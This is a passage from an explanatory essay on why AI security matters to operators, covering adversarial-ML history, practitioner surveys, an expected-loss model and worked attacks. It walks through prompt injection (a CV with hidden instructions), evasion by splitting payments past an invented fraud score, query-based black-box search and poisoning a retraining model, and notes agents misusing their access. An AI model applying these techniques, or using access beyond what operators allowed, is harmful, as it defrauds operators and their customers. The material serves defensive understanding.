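# Why AI security became an operational concern in critical infrastructure, finance, healthcare and national security

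## What AI security is and how it began as a research subject

AI security means protecting machine-learning systems from people who manipulate, corrupt or steal them, and preventing the systems from misusing their access. It overlaps with ordinary computer security because a machine-learning system is also software on a server. But some attacks don't require a stolen password or a programming error. The attacker supplies data that makes the system return a wrong or damaging result, even though it is running as its developers built it.

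Research on AI security goes back to the early 2000s, and until about 2022 university researchers and a few company laboratories did most of it. The subject now concerns operators, which are organisations such as utilities, banks, hospitals and ministries that run AI systems in their own services. Some operators also run operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers behind physical processes such as power, water and transport, where a wrong output can move a valve or a switch.

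### Models and the ways to attack them

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program adjusts those numbers over many examples until the model's outputs come close to the right answers. For a spam filter, the examples are emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. After training, the filter sorts new emails as they arrive, a phase researchers call deployment or test time. The two phases can overlap because some filters keep training on the mail they receive.

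A predictive model, such as a spam filter, turns measurements or records into a score, a class or a forecast. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces text from the instructions and documents that people give it. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending emails or editing a database, through software tools.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Spammers do this when they misspell the words a filter looks for and pad the message with harmless ones.

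Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the model learns a fault the attacker wants. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes such an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages full of dictionary words, and after training on them the filter is more likely to reject legitimate mail.

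Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it, without obtaining its files. For example, a firm could send many sentences to a rival's paid translation service and train its own model on the translations.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. A job applicant might hide an instruction in his CV, in white text on a white page, for the employer's screening model to rank him first. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, cite an attack on ChatGPT in which malicious user input, placed alongside a legitimate instruction, extracted confidential information about the model or its training data. This technique is much newer than the others because it requires a model that follows instructions in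 ordinary language.

### What counts as an attack

People use "AI attack" and "AI failure" loosely for at least three different things. The first is an attack on an AI system, as when a thief splits a purchase into small amounts so that a bank's fraud model lets a stolen card through. The second is an attack that uses AI, as when a fraudster has a language model write phishing emails; the victim may own no AI at all. The third is a failure with no attacker, as when an image classifier misreads scans from a new machine because they differ from its training examples.

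AI security, as used here, covers attacks on AI systems and also AI agents that, even without an outside attacker, use their access in ways their operators never allowed. Such an agent can do the same damage as an intruder with the same access rights. The first precaution against both is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs.

Attacks on AI systems are not always easy to distinguish from accidents. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it retrain itself on what other users wrote to it. Kakkad and colleagues recount that within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets like the ones users had sent it. Nobody had broken into anything, and one could call it a design mistake. Kumar and colleagues (2020) nevertheless treat Tay as a case of poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an interview study that excludes accidental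 failures. That seems right, because the users chose the data and the data caused the harm.

### From spam filters to adversarial images

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first paper in the field to 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters that score a message by adding up a weight for each word. Changing a few heavily weighted words could get spam past the filter while keeping the message readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more broadly whether machine learning was suitable at all when an opponent is trying to defeat it, and divided the possible attacks into those on a system's training and those on the trained system in use.

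Spammers found ways to evade filters without waiting for published research. In 2005 they began putting their text inside images, where word-based filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and text-recognition software, and spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat both. The field therefore had real opponents from the beginning, and the people who ran mail filters dealt with them as part of their job.

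For a while, some researchers hoped that more complicated models would be harder to fool. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tested it with their own attacks. Against one nonlinear model, their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the model's mathematical form. Biggio and his co-workers then fooled nonlinear models, including neural networks, by using the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to evade PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust.

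Szegedy and colleagues also found the weakness, while studying what image-recognition networks learn in training. Their paper circulated at the end of 2013 and appeared at a conference in 2014. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change the network's answer, and expected the object or its background to look visibly different. Instead, the changes were almost imperceptible. Researchers came to call such pictures adversarial examples.

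The finding drew computer-vision researchers into the field. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject on the preprint server arXiv in the two years before their survey. They also complained that newcomers were rediscovering old results, and that many followed the first image work in looking for the smallest possible change to an input. That approach suits research into how a network behaves, but an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change and will alter the input as much as the situation allows to get the wrong answer he wants.

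Defences lagged behind attacks. Early defences filtered suspicious inputs or retrained the model on known attacks, and they failed once attackers adapted to them. Later ones had mathematical guarantees but often made the model less accurate. In a 2019 talk that Kumar and colleagues quote, the researcher Nicholas Carlini compared the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon, the mathematician who developed its theory.

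### Why operators could leave it to researchers

Around 2020, an operator had reasonable grounds for setting these papers aside. Many of them assumed a white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters and can compute gradients from them. A black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and see outputs, often needed hundreds or thousands of tries. Researchers usually measured the share of altered test images that a network still classified correctly, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) called it unclear how this test applied to deployed systems.

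*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies including Meta, argued that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. In a 2023 talk, they traced the paper to a July 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. The seminar opened with a survey of practitioners' views on machine-learning security, whose title began with the question "Why do so?"

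How much access did outsiders have in practice? Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, put that to 271 people who worked on AI systems and compared the answers with what published attacks require. The answers split the attacks sharply:

- White-box evasion, which needs the model itself and a way to submit inputs, was open to outsiders in 4.1% of cases.
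- Evasion without access to the model's internals was open to outsiders in 34.6%.
- Training data was out of outsiders' reach for 71.6% of respondents and public for 6.6%. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 had assumed an attacker who could alter 10 to 30% of it.
- Most of the black-box evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported. Operators tended to allow hardly any queries or an unlimited number.

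Grosse and colleagues concluded that research had been "too generous with the attacker". But 34.6% is a lot of systems, and each of the six attacks they examined was possible somewhere in the sample. The team recruited volunteers through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so the percentages describe the respondents better than industry at large. Still, the survey supports operators who doubted the typical paper much more than those who concluded that no attack was possible.

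Others questioned whether real attackers would have a motive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. In some cases, a real attacker would not have achieved his goal. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was hard to identify anyone else who would want to attack it. The objection has lasted for one kind of system, the network-intrusion detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally cannot read a deployed detector's gradients, and that its owners do not design it for outsiders to query.

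The harm from a wrong answer was also usually limited, because few models decided anything important on their own. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 practitioners whose jobs give a rough idea of ordinary commercial machine learning at the time: sales forecasts, property valuations, product recommendations and call transcripts. A bad forecast loses money, but someone usually has the chance to notice it before it does more damage. A few of the 21 worked in banking or defence. The only one who remembered attacks on models coming up in an assigned task was a defence contractor, who said that to many engineers the subject "sounds like a boogeyman".

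### Why defences stayed on paper

Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and wrote up the answers from the standpoint of the engineers who build machine-learning systems and the security responders who have to act when someone attacks them. They report in the paper's introduction that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In the findings section they give the figure as 22 of 25, because three government bodies gave no usable answer. Both figures are nearly nine in ten.

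A flaw found in ordinary software gets a number in a public register and a severity score, and companies can scan their machines for it. Nothing equivalent existed for models. A responder who suspected an attack had no settled list of evidence to collect, which might include the model file, the queries or the training data, and no standard way to isolate one model from the systems around it. Microsoft could suspend Tay, but a company may not be able to suspend a model inside devices it has already sold. Nobody could say how to check that a patched model had lost the weakness and kept its performance.

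The study covered 28 organisations, too few to represent an economy, and relied on what their staff said about them. The figure of 25 measures preparedness rather than losses, since an organisation can lack tools for years without being attacked.

Later studies examined how practitioners think about AI security. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 interviews with practitioners. In 13 of them the practitioner brought up a defence, and all 13 named ordinary measures such as passwords and encryption. Only eight mentioned anything that protects the model itself, and they often regarded it as a routine part of the data pipeline. One practitioner described common criminals who exploited gaps in the AI for semi-automated fraud and had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer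 and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of the subject influenced how they saw the threat.

Mink and colleagues examined the reasons in the most depth. They recruited data scientists and data engineers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and didn't mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting only people who cared about it. Nearly half of the 21 participants had not heard of attacks on models, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Only one had tested a model against such attacks before release, a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system with authorisation to find its weaknesses. None monitored a running model for signs of attack.

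Some of the 21 were wrong about how the attacks work. One, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, thought that attackers would need deep access to the company's servers to use adversarial examples. Access to the query service would probably have been enough. The survey by Grosse and colleagues found a different error among researchers, who had assumed that attackers have more access than they do.

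Even people who understood the danger had trouble acting on it because of how their companies worked. The team that gathered data often did not know what the modellers did with it, and the modellers assumed that the data was clean. Security departments were separate from both, and a manager at a bank said his team had never worked on a project with security. Several interviewees thought that protecting the model was someone else's job, but they did not agree on whose. Defences also required time and expensive specialists, and they could lower accuracy. An economic forecaster said a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it did not want to lose money. Many interviewees would have used a defence built into the software libraries they already had, but none of them knew of one.

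The sample was small, young and mostly male, and Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from it. A later survey by Kakkad and colleagues provides weak support for the same finding, since only 12 professionals responded. Among them, concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in cybersecurity but not with one in machine learning.

Outside pressure does not seem to have made up for the lack of interest within. The practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues learned what their projects, degrees and clients required, and one had taken security certificates to reassure big clients. Employers assigned general security training, which covered subjects such as passwords and phishing. None of the 21 practitioners reported learning about attacks on models from that training or from a certificate course. The researchers knew of no certificate that covered such attacks,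 so clients had none to require.

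## How deployment turned a model's weakness into an operator's loss

AI security could become a concern for operators without models becoming easier to fool, because a weakness costs an operator money only when somebody exploits it, nobody notices in time, and the wrong output leads to a payment, a diagnosis or another consequential act. At least one of these conditions was missing for most of the models that practitioners described in the early 2020s.

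Five changes have made the conditions easier to meet:

- More organisations use AI, so there are more models to attack.
- Model outputs trigger actions, where they used to advise a person who then decided.
- Models read material that outsiders write, such as emails, invoices and customer messages.
- AI systems hold credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program log in to other systems.
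- Attackers automate their attempts.

The evidence for these changes is uneven. Large surveys cover how many firms use AI, and smaller ones cover agents. The evidence on credentials is mostly official warnings, and the best evidence of automation comes from attacks on ordinary computer networks.

### A simple expression for the loss

A short multiplication shows how the changes combine:

expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate × share not caught × loss per case

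Attempts are the number of times a year that someone tries to get a wrong output from the model. The success rate is the share of attempts that produce one. The share not caught is the proportion of those wrong outputs that no person or later control stops before they do harm, and the loss per case is the average cost of each one that gets through. Only the success rate describes the model, and researchers usually measured that. The other three terms depend on the attackers and on how the operator uses the model.

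In an invented example, a company receives invoices by email, and a model decides whether the company should pay each one. Fraudsters send 1,000 forged invoices a year, and the model approves 5% of them, or 50. A clerk checks every invoice the model approves but misses 2% of the forgeries, so the company pays one forged invoice a year and loses $10,000.

The company then lets the model pay invoices alone. The bank's checks and a few suspicious colleagues still stop some of the forgeries, but 30 of the 50 now get through. Later the fraudsters automate their work and send ten times as many forgeries.

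| Invented case | Attempts | Success rate | Share not caught | Loss per case | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk checks each approval | 1,000 | 5% | 2% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The model pays alone | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| The model pays alone, with ten times the attempts | 10,000 | 5% | 60% | $10,000 | $3,000,000 |

The model is equally weak in all three cases, and a laboratory test would give the same result each time. The loss is 300 times larger in the last case because removing the clerk multiplies it by 30 and automation multiplies that by ten. If the company had kept the clerk and she had still caught 98% of the forgeries, the extra attempts would have raised the loss only to $100,000.

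### Correlated failures and rare disasters

The expression gives only an average, and two companies with the same average can have very different years. Suppose the 1,000 forgeries all differ, and each has a separate 3% chance of getting past both the model and the later checks. The company whose model pays invoices on its own will then lose money on roughly 20 to 40 of them in most years. Now suppose the fraudsters send 1,000 copies of one forgery, and there is a 5% chance that it is a kind the model accepts. The company loses nothing in 19 years out of 20. In the remaining year, the model approves all 1,000, 600 get past the later checks, and the company loses $6 million. The expected yearly loss is $300,000 in both cases. Companies that buy the same model can also have that bad year at the same time.

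Estimates of expected loss based on past losses can miss rare disasters. If an attacker has a 1 in 200 chance each year of emptying a company's payment account of $20 million, that adds $100,000 to the company's expected yearly loss. But ten years of records would most likely contain no such theft, so an estimate based on them would leave it out. Even an accurate yearly average would not show that a single loss of that size might bankrupt the company.

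The terms also affect one another. A clerk who faces ten times as many forgeries may get tired and catch a smaller share of them, and fraudsters who never get paid may give up. The expression leaves out the clerk's salary, the honest invoices a stricter model would reject, and harms that are hard to price, such as exposed patient records.

Few operators could supply the numbers for this expression. The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed did not watch for attacks, so they had no count of attempts. The expression is more useful for comparing two ways of running the same model than for setting a budget.

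### More organisations use AI

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a national sample of businesses whether they have used AI "in any business function" in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% had between November 2025 and January 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports from the same survey that the share was 22% by the end of July 2026.

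Older Census figures on AI use are not directly comparable with newer ones because the question changed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives the earlier wording, which asked about AI "in producing goods or services" and so left out firms that used it only for accounts or marketing. The research group EIG puts the share of firms using AI at 10% in September 2025 under the old question and 17.3% in November under the new one. Most of that increase probably came from the change in wording.

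The Census question counts even minor uses of AI, so a shop whose owner asked a chatbot for a slogan last week counts the same as a bank that uses AI to check for fraud. Tran cites a February Census survey in which about half of the businesses using AI appeared not to use it for any of the listed tasks. About 117,000 businesses responded during the three-month period, only about 10% of those contacted.

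AI use varies widely with firm size. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by number of employees, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%.

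Other surveys produce much higher numbers. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of business executives in November 2025 found that 78% of the American workforce was employed at firms that used AI. Allen thinks this differs from the Census figure mainly because of sampling and weighting, since firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms and employ 56% of workers. But weighting raises the Census figure to only 32%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The wording of the questions and who answered them probably matter more than he allows.

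Even by the Census figures, about a fifth more firms were using AI in July 2026 than at the start of the year. If each firm attracted as many attacks as before and nothing else changed, total losses would also rise by about a fifth, a small increase compared with the factor of 30 from removing the clerk.

### Outputs that trigger actions

Large companies show most clearly that models have begun to act. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, conducted in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

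McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, so its question comes closer than the Census question to describing the invoice model that pays on its own. However, the results count respondents rather than companies, rely on respondents' own description of their use as "scaling", and don't show how many of an agent's actions a person approves first. Use within any one function was still low. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that, across organisations of all sizes, 12% of respondents said they were scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing.

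Most firms still keep a person involved. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help workers with their tasks, not to replace them. In a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, covered in MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, just 6% of small-business workers who used AI said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. AI has therefore moved furthest from advising to acting in large organisations, which also tend to make larger payments and hold more records.

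Human review reduces losses only to the extent that the reviewer checks the model's decisions. If the clerk in the example begins to trust the model and skims its approvals, she may miss 20% of the forgeries instead of 2%. The expected loss would then rise from $10,000 to $100,000, even though the official procedure hadn't changed.

A company can also have good reasons to remove her. Suppose she costs $60,000 a year. If 100 forgeries arrive in a year, her checks prevent $29,000 in losses, so the company saves money by letting the model pay alone. If 1,000 arrive, her checks prevent $290,000 in losses, and dismissing her is a mistake. The break-even point is about 207 forgeries a year, and a company that does not count forgeries will not know when it has passed that number.

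### Inputs from outsiders and access to other systems

A model that processes invoices has to read what strangers send. A fraudster can reach it without a stolen password because the company publishes the address for invoices. He has no such access to a model that forecasts sales from the company's own records. Grosse and colleagues found a sizeable minority of systems open to evasion by outsiders, and every system that reads incoming mail adds to that minority.

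Adoption surveys offer only indirect evidence of what share of AI systems read text written by outsiders. Among the tasks for which workers use generative AI, Bonney and colleagues put writing or editing at 85% and document analysis at 47%. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* lists customer service and bookkeeping among the four most common uses of AI in small firms. Customer service involves messages from outsiders, and bookkeeping often involves their invoices. Neither survey separates documents from outside a firm from those its own staff wrote, so that share remains unknown.

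Credentials mainly affect the loss per case. If the invoice model can only approve a payment, a successful forgery costs the company one payment. If it can also log in to the supplier database and change bank details, a single forgery could divert every later payment to that supplier. If ten payments of $10,000 are diverted before the supplier complains, the loss per case is $100,000, and 1,000 attempts cost the company $3 million instead of $300,000, the same increase that ten times as many attempts would have caused.

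Government agencies in Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have warned that agents may have excessively broad access to outside systems, data and tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) summarises their longer joint report in guidance covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The agencies say problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions, which would also raise the share not caught. These warnings are weaker evidence than a count of agents with this kind of access, but neither the Census Bureau's core question nor McKinsey's question on agents covers what the systems can log in to.

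Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were deliberately targeting companies' own AI models to steal credentials and take over cloud accounts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Keys to commercial AI services are also valuable in themselves. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes campaigns, recorded on Amazon's decoy systems, in which attackers searched for such keys and used the stolen ones to pay for further searches.

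### Attackers automate their attempts

Google has said that human constraints historically limited how far cyberattacks could scale. People had to find targets, study them and try to break in, and skilled people are scarce. The NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

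On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) defines these as software in which agents built on language models automate stages of an attack, and names five, including ARTEX and PentAGI. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, notes that CISA did not say how many incidents there were or which federal agencies were affected.

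CISA also stated that the frameworks do not change the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target. The frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes into each, which raises the number of attempts in the expression.

The alert concerns attacks that use AI against ordinary networks, and CISA did not report that anyone had used the frameworks to fool a deployed model. That they could be used this way is an inference, though a fairly small one, because black-box evasion often takes hundreds of queries, which are tedious to send by hand but easy to automate. An operator that limits how many inputs one sender can submit still has some protection.

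ARTEX is the best-documented of the frameworks. A developer released it in July 2026 as a free tool for authorised testing, and the FBI issued a warning about it on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that, in the FBI's view, ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at once and people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The tool is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services.

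Press accounts of the FBI warning can confuse attempted intrusions with successful ones. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that a compromise affecting customers of the backup service ConnectWise had enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments. IBTimes UK said this figure counted attempted sign-ins, which fits better with iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), which reports that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments. If the larger figure counts attempts, the success rate would be about 7%. The iAfrica article also describes a campaign in which a Chinese espionage group targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4.5%. Both counts of successes are minimums, and without figures from before ARTEX there is no way to tell from them whether automation changed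 the success rate.

Cheaper attempts also give attackers a reason to pursue targets they would once have ignored. In the invoice example, a forgery earns the fraudster $10 on average at the company with the clerk and $300 at the company without her. If each forgery takes $50 worth of a person's time, only the second company is worth attacking. If software cuts the cost to $1, both are. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, makes a similar point about networks in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). He says skilled attackers used to save their attention for valuable targets, but agents can examine everyone.

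Losses may not rise in proportion to the number of attempts, because ten thousand forged invoices are much easier to notice than ten. The frameworks currently give up stealth for speed, and CISA advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity. But detection helps only if someone can act on it. Roth observes that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. If all 10,000 invoices arrive overnight, a model that pays immediately will have approved 500 forgeries before the accounts department comes in, unless the company limits how much the model can pay in one night.

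## How attackers manipulate models that score, classify and forecast

Attackers can use evasion or data poisoning against a predictive model to raise the success rate in the expected-loss expression. Model extraction makes evasion easier by giving attackers a copy of the model, though it doesn't itself produce a wrong output.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of these attacks. It places grey-box attackers, who know part of the system, between white-box and black-box attackers. A grey-box fraudster might know which payment details a bank's model uses but not how much weight it gives each one.

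### How an evasion attack works

An attacker first works out which parts of an input they can change. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes a card thief who chooses the amount of a payment and may know some fixed details of the card. The thief usually knows nothing about the cardholder's past spending, which the bank's model also takes into account.

He then looks for a change that makes the model err. Researchers write this search as an optimisation problem:

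maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- x is the original input as a list of numbers, such as the amount of a payment and the age of the account.
- δ (delta) is the change, with a zero for everything the attacker can't alter.
- f(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered input.
- y is the correct answer, for example "fraud".
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. Training makes it small across many examples, and the attacker tries to make it large for one.
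- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on it. Researchers may measure size by the number of values changed, by the largest single change, or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An attacker with full access can compute the gradient of L, which shows how each number in the input affects the loss. They slightly change each number they control in the direction that raises the loss, trim the total change if it exceeds ε, and repeat. This method is called projected gradient descent. An older and faster version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step.

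In image research, ε is usually small enough that a person would not notice the change. According to Lunghi and colleagues, card thieves don't need to hide their changes from people, because investigators look at only a few of the most suspicious payments. But the altered payment must still move the money, just as an altered malicious program must still run. NIST cites two studies in which attacks designed for images produced impossible inputs when applied to network data. For example, an attack might call for a connection with a negative duration.

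### An invented fraud model

Suppose a bank scores every payment with this formula and blocks any payment that scores above zero:

score = 2 × amount in thousands of dollars + 1.5 if the payee is new − account age in years − 2

The bank treats a payee as new for a week after the first payment. A thief who has taken over a one-year-old account tries to send $2,000 to a new payee. The score is 4 + 1.5 − 1 − 2 = 2.5, so the bank blocks the payment.

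The thief can't make the account older, and if he waits a week for the payee to stop being new, the owner may notice, so he lowers the amount instead. He sends three payments of about $667, each of which scores 1.33 + 1.5 − 1 − 2, or about −0.17. All three pass, so he gets the full $2,000. The optimisation formula covers only the change to a single payment, but the attack works because he can send the smaller payment repeatedly.

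How he finds an amount that passes depends on his access to the model:

| What the thief has | How he finds the amount | What it costs him |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | He calculates that the score reaches zero at $750 | A bribe or a break-in at the bank, but no blocked payments |
| The bank's answers to his payments | He tries $2,000, $1,000 and $500 on three similar stolen accounts, and the third passes | Two accounts |
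| A general idea of how banks work | He guesses that banks watch large payments and sends small ones | Smaller takings, and some accounts if he guesses wrong |

The bank can stop the split by scoring the running total that an account has sent to new payees that week, without making the model more robust in the mathematical sense. The second payment then brings the total to $1,333 and the score to about 1.17, so the bank blocks it and the thief leaves with $667. The bank also blocks an honest customer who pays a new builder in instalments, so it needs staff to take calls from customers like him.

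### Searching with queries

Black-box attackers learn from the model's outputs. If the model returns a confidence score, they can make small changes to an input and use the changes in the score to estimate the gradient. If it returns only a decision, they can start from an input that the model accepts and move step by step towards the one they want accepted, undoing any step that leads to a rejection.

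Published research may overstate how well attacks work. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that earlier studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Its own research indicates that the attacks do worse against commercial cloud services, and it attributes the difference to common mistakes in the published experiments.

In card fraud, every query to the detection model is also an attempted theft, and the thief can lose the use of the card if it fails. The thief therefore has to make money while still learning which payments the model accepts. Lunghi and colleagues built an attack for these conditions using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The program draws each payment's values from a probability distribution, submits the payment, and shifts the distribution towards values that get through.

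In one test on simulated payments, the attacker could not see the histories of the customer or the payment terminal. Over the first 300 attempts, 24% got past a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and 80% got past a neural network. Over 4,000 attempts, 28% got past the random forest and 97% got past the neural network. The two models had missed about 18% and 19% of ordinary fraud, respectively, so a bank that compared them only on past fraud would have seen little reason to prefer either.

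If the attacker loses a card each time a payment is blocked, 300 attempts against the random forest use up 228 cards and 300 against the neural network use up 60. The random forest blocked more of these attempts, but it did much worse on real European card payments from 2013, where between 64% and 91% of 4,000 attempts got past it, depending on how much the attacker knew and controlled. The published data hides what most of the columns mean, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the attacker could change. Each detector tested was also simpler than a bank's, with one model and one rule against extreme values.

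### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for attackers who used the mathematical methods described in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures and misuse, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained records from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the model could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which went to human analysts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers picked out 100 adversarial pages, whose makers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

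Later accounts of this case differ. NIST puts the number of uncertain pages at 4,600. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes more than 9,000 phishing sites that "evaded a commercial detector". That overstates the result, because the detector had flagged the pages as uncertain and analysts reviewed them.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, which suggests that the winners saved queries by spending more of their own time. Of 88 research papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave any cost in dollars and none included human effort.

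*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against intrusion detectors that keep learning, and criticises earlier reviews for treating models as fixed. An attacker who has used 300 queries to find a weak spot may have to start again after the next update.

The usual reply is that attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. In *Adversarial Attacks on Phishing Webpage Detectors via Heuristic Search Techniques*, Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo used similar search methods to alter phishing pages so that they evaded detectors while still looking and working the same. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*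 doubts that gradient attacks matter for intrusion detectors, but it calls blind changes that need no queries trivially easy to generate.

Criminals have also tried to fool deployed models with even simpler methods, sometimes successfully. NIST reports that ID.me, an American identity-checking service, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of someone else. Prosecutors say that a New Jersey man later got fake driving licences past the service while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

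Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about the methods most attackers use, though the empty search of the incident database is weak evidence because victims who see the altered input seldom learn how the attacker made it. In their slides, they concede of the claim in their title, "We cannot prove it (yet)." But simple methods can still evade a model, as when a thief halves the amount until a payment passes. The objection is a good reason to test a model against simple guesses first, but it doesn't justify skipping tests.

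### Poisoning a model that keeps learning

Frequent retraining makes evasion tricks less effective over time, but it also means the model learns from records that outsiders helped create. NIST describes campaigns, at about the time of the Tay incident, in which attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects malicious files, and caused it to misclassify the family. Both systems updated themselves continuously from the data they received.

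The invented bank could have the same problem. Suppose it retrains its model every month and records a payment as genuine unless a customer disputes it. A fraudster opens several accounts and sends large payments between them. When the bank blocks one and calls to check, he confirms that he made it. After he has made enough of these payments, retraining lowers the weight on the amount from 2 to 0.7, and a $2,000 payment from a stolen one-year-old account scores −0.1 and passes. He has paid some fees and waited a few months, but he still has the money he sent to himself. At a large bank he might need thousands of payments to have any effect, and that many might raise suspicion.

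Nobody seems to have documented gradual poisoning of a working fraud model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists the gradual poisoning of systems such as fraud detectors as a direction for research. It also describes models that learn over time as more resistant to traditional poisoning than models trained once on a fixed dataset.

An attacker who can edit the operator's stored records can do more damage. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, using a network-intrusion detector that learned new kinds of attack in four rounds. A neural network trained only on new examples tends to forget old ones, so the detector kept a small store of past traffic and was retrained on it in each round. The attacker had write access to the store but no access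 to the model.

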